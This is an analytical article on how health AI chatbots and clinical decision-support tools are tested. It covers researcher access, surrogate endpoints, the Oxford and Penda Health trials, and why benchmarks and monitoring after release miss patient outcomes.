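**Guaranteed access for researchers.** Some developers already run access programmes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gives safety researchers free API credit, typically $1,000, subject to its standard usage policies. Such programmes reduce researchers' costs, but the company still decides who qualifies and can end the programme. Under guaranteed access, any qualified researcher could test a product on published terms, without the company approving the study's design.

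A law could require companies to give outside researchers API access, but hospitals wouldn't have to wait for one. OpenEvidence and its competitors now want hospital contracts, so a large hospital chain could make that access a condition of signing, along with a promise not to withdraw it after a bad result. The access would need to cover the version that the hospital's doctors use.

Independent testers need legal protection because safety testing can look like misuse. A researcher who poses as a suicidal user in thousands of conversations may break a chatbot's terms of use and lose their account or face legal threats. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) proposes a safe harbour to protect researchers who test in good faith. It found in February 2025 that no major developer offered such protection in comprehensive form. Safe-harbour rules would need to cover patients'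 privacy and the reporting of dangerous faults, but they needn't let a company approve the findings.

Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training on them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for tests of weapons-related misuse and other hazards. Health testers could do the same, but secrecy makes conflicting results harder to explain. Feng and colleagues couldn't work out exactly why their results differed from NYU's, partly because NYU's questions weren't public.

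Test questions also become less secret with use, because the company receives every question a tester puts to its product. A contract could forbid the company from keeping the questions or training on them, but it is more reliable to write new questions for each round. The tester can then publish the old ones so that other researchers can check the earlier scores.

**Public or pooled funding.** A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support this work. Pooling would make a tester's income depend less on any one company's goodwill, as it did for pollution auditors in Gujarat. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund, so the companies could still influence which tests get money. They might be more willing to pay for tests of weapons risks than for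 a study of wrong drug doses.

Fortune (2026) published an opinion piece arguing that the proposed FRONTIER Act would make independent verification a separate profession, like financial auditing. The article is about the most advanced models and catastrophic risks. Health AI would probably need its own programme, and a government could pay for one without taking money from the companies.

The testing programme would need few doctors. With NYU's method, three physicians each rate 100 answers from a product, which takes 25 hours in total at five minutes per rating. Testing 20 products four times a year would take 2,000 hours, or roughly one doctor working full-time. Detecting rare dangerous answers would require many more questions, but even 1,000 per product would take only about ten doctors.

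## Does a good score mean that patients are safer?

Even a fully independent tester with good access would usually produce a score, such as the share of answers that doctors rated safe. Patients care about whether they recover, get worse or die. A score is only a surrogate endpoint for these outcomes, and surrogate endpoints have misled doctors before.

### A heart drug that improved the wrong thing

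Researchers use surrogate endpoints because the outcomes that matter are often rare or slow to appear. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as an example of a surrogate that works. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have shown that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes. So a company with a new blood pressure drug only has to show that it lowers blood pressure.

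Flecainide is a famous example of a drug that improved a measurement without making patients safer. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and these can turn into a fatal rhythm. Flecainide suppresses the extra beats, so doctors expected it to save lives. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes the trial that began testing this idea in 1987. It compared drug with placebo only in patients whose extra beats had already responded to treatment. In 1989 an interim analysis showed more deaths among patients taking flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and the researchers stopped both. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

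A small trial of a related drug, lorcainide, had a further problem, because its heart rhythm results could not include patients who had died. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, 2 of the 24 patients on lorcainide whose rhythm was recorded after six weeks had severe disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who started lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo.

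The philosopher Bennett Holman considers the heart-drug episode a case of massive sponsorship bias, according to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*. But a university that counted extra heartbeats without company funding would also have concluded that flecainide worked.

An AI system's benchmark score can improve while more patients get the wrong treatment, whoever writes the test. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of patients get the wrong treatment. A new version is wrong in only 5% of cases, but doctors trust it more and catch only 30% of its errors. The score rises from 90% to 95%, but the share of patients who get the wrong treatment also rises, from 2% to 3.5%.

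Researchers would need several trials showing that patients do better with higher-scoring products before they could rely on a benchmark the way doctors rely on blood pressure. Nobody seems to have shown this for any health benchmark.

### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether a chatbot's medical knowledge helps the person using it. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and recruited 1,298 people in Britain to play the patient, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). They randomly assigned participants to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants said what the condition might be and where they should seek help. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly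 to the three models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | Over 40% for those who used a search engine | No better or worse than people using a model |

The figure for search engines comes from the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, which reports that the difference in diagnosis was statistically meaningful.

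The last column is more relevant to safety than the fall from 95% to 35%, which got most of the attention. Even by themselves, the models chose the wrong action 44% of the time, so perfect communication wouldn't have made them safe. Lumley (2026) points out in *Medical chatbots* that people's decisions about where to go were not measurably better or worse with a chatbot than without one.

The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely to see where information was lost. Participants left some details out because they didn't know which ones mattered. In the scenario about bleeding on the brain, one participant wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get help immediately. Another called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested resting in a dark room.

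Lumley points out that the second participant had left out the sudden onset, one of the main signs of this kind of bleeding, although some reports treat the case as a chatbot overreacting to a small change in wording. A doctor would have asked about the onset, and Lumley considers knowing what to ask part of the skill.

Vignettes hardly test the skill of getting the important facts from a patient, because they already include those facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted. If diagnosis depends this heavily on the history, a test that supplies the history leaves out much of what a doctor does.

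Information was also lost when the chatbots replied. A GP who co-wrote the study says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but participants didn't always notice or remember it. The chatbots also mixed good advice with bad. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I feel dizzy" and the chatbot provides a lot of relevant medical information before asking the question that should have come first.

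The participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to type much. The trial also used only ten scenarios and took place in late 2024, with models that were state-of-the-art then but are now old.

The GP says studies of triage with newer models suggest the same problems remain. That may be right, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full trial with people using a 2026 model. Researchers in China ran a similar experiment comparing DeepSeek with a search engine. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to its registry record, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, but its results don't seem to be public.

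### The Penda Health study

Clinicians know better than patients which facts to enter into an AI assistant. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

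In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's other figures imply that they made about 29 diagnostic errors in every 100 visits, compared with about 35 for clinicians without the tool, and about 49 treatment errors, compared with about 57.

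Patients in the AI group didn't clearly do better. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of them said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The calls reached fewer than 40% of patients.

OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI. The result for patients appears in the paper's introduction but not in its abstract, which mentions only the fall in errors and the clinicians' approval.

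The doctors judged only the clinicians' notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about a fifth longer than their colleagues'. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16 minutes compared with 13.

How Penda managed its staff mattered a great deal, and a benchmark score for GPT-4o does not measure that. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts acted on few of them, and their treatment errors were only 4% lower than among clinicians who could not see them, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then fixed technical problems, coached its staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group that could see the alerts, while it stayed at 40%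 in the other group.

Two reviews of an earlier version of the tool also reached very different results. Penda's own quality team checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians had copied 67 of these into their final notes. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be less than 1 in 3,000, so the two teams probably used different standards for harm.

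### The randomised trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger test of patient outcomes at Penda's clinics. Some of its authors work for Penda, but none work for OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Six Kenyan family doctors, who didn't know which group a patient was in, decided whether treatment had failed within 14 days. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and dying.

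Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401.

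The notes again showed better diagnoses and treatment plans. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that finding in its headline and the result for patients below it.

The tool may still be useful. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and few improvements in primary care are that large. Their estimate allows for anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Across both groups, six patients died and 27 went to hospital, far too few to compare. The researchers cite a calculation that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

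A study in Nigeria shows more directly how notes can mislead. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. Academic doctors who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But doctors at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement.

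Laboratory tests also showed that the model's feedback led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and didn't significantly increase the number of cases found. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. Their result is a reason to be more cautious about the 13% fall in treatment errors at Penda, which was also measured by doctors reading notes.

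### Other trials with patients

The most impressive positive trial may be one from China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, use it with staff help, or see the specialist without using it. The chatbot took a history and sent the specialist a report. Consultations took 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who didn't use it, and patients found communication easier.

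These are real benefits in a crowded hospital, but they aren't health outcomes. A visit could be shorter because the doctor already knew the patient's history or because nobody asked follow-up questions. The specialists also rated the reports far more helpful than the usual ones, which isn't surprising because those gave only the patient's age and sex.

Mental health trials measure symptoms directly, and their results differ. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which users improved more than people on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that giving new and expectant mothers a chatbot didn't reduce anxiety or depression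 over a year. These results don't contradict each other, because the chatbots and patients were different.

Google tested a chatbot with 98 real patients at a Boston clinic. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). That is encouraging, but with only 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

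Trials can measure whether medical AI saves lives. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, describes a randomised trial in which an AI alert reduced deaths, typically after staff moved high-risk patients to intensive care. That alert wasn't a language model, but a planned trial of a language model in intensive care, listed by MedPath, will record deaths within 90 days.

### What people would otherwise have

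Supporters of faster release argue that AI should be compared with the care people would otherwise get, which for many is a web search, a hurried visit or nothing. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. Even at Penda, which has an active quality programme, reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of visits conducted without the AI tool.

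Delay therefore harms patients too, although they are harder to identify. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinical officer in Nairobi who says that without AI Consult she would have sent home a baby with a heart defect. In the first Penda study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. AI Consult was running silently and had raised several red alerts, but nobody can know whether seeing them would have saved the patient. A baby in the group whose clinicians had the tool also died after red alerts that the clinician may not have seen.

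This argument is fairly persuasive for AI Consult. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the trial's range corresponds to between 5,200 fewer and 400 more treatment failures a year. The model costs about four cents per patient, and a clinician makes the final decision. Penda could reasonably keep using the tool while researchers collect better evidence.

The argument is weaker for chatbots that advise the public, because the Oxford trial made this comparison and found no gain over what people already use. Newer models may do better, and people who can't easily see a doctor might benefit more than the trial's participants, who live in a country with free health care.

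Some people who ask a chatbot about their health would otherwise see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* cites a KFF poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Whether a chatbot helps or harms can depend on what patients had planned to do before consulting it. Suppose 100 people with emergencies consult a chatbot that correctly tells 90 of them to go to hospital and tells the other 10 to wait. If all 100 had planned to go, the chatbot does harm, because the 10 told to wait stay home. If all 100 had planned to stay home, and half of those told to go follow the advice, the chatbot helps, because 45 more people go to hospital.

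| Would have gone to hospital anyway | Now wrongly stay home | Now go because of the chatbot | Net change in people treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 6 | 18 | 12 more |
| 90 of 100 | 9 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 fewer |

The chatbot's score is 90% in both cases, and no benchmark could distinguish between them. To weigh the harm of releasing a chatbot against the harm of delaying it, researchers need to know what users would have done without it. They can ask people what they plan to do before the chatbot answers, then check what they did. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which Cotte and colleagues compared people's intentions with the care they got. They found that an AI symptom checker reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care.

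A trial built into a product's release would be even better. A company could offer a new health feature to a random half of consenting users three months before the other half, and outside researchers could use hospital records to compare emergency admissions and deaths. Some people in the second group would use a rival chatbot in the meantime, which would make any difference harder to detect. The trial would also need to recruit people when they ask about worrying symptoms, because most users are healthy.

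A trial of 100,000 patients is too large for a chain of 16 clinics. But more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, so OpenAI would need only about one in 3,000 of them.

### What monitoring after release misses

Without such trials, companies and regulators have to rely on monitoring. Monitoring can show that a new version has started recommending a wrong dose, refuses more questions than the last one, or tells more people to go to hospital. OpenAI's automated checks of ChatGPT conversations, for example, examine what the chatbot wrote, but the conversations rarely include what happened to the user afterwards.

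*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* shows what a typical log contains. The researchers studied 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker. The log recorded each user's age, sex and symptoms, the tool's advice, and what the user said they intended to do next. A user who intended to see a doctor may not have gone, and the log doesn't show whether the advice was right.

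The missing outcomes are also unlikely to be random. If a chatbot sends someone to hospital for what turns out to be indigestion, they may come back and complain. But a user who has a heart attack after the chatbot tells them to rest may never use it again, and the log will look like an ordinary conversation. As with the lorcainide patients, the worst results can disappear from the data. A company that relies on complaints would therefore tend to make its chatbot less cautious.

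User satisfaction isn't much better evidence that patients are safer. At Penda, patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted.

Incident reports capture only the most visible failures. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports over the ten weeks and almost 40,000 visits of the first study, but reviewers found treatment errors in about half of the visits they sampled. Most of those errors probably did no lasting harm, but the incident reports can't show how many did.

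Companies could learn more by contacting a sample of users. In the Kenyan trial, research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, kept calling those who didn't answer, and lost touch with only about 1% of all patients. A chatbot company could ask users who mention chest pain for permission to call a week later. It could also check later hospital visits for people who have connected their medical records, though these people already have a doctor and may be safer than other users. Without a comparison group, neither method would show whether the same people would have done better with a web search.
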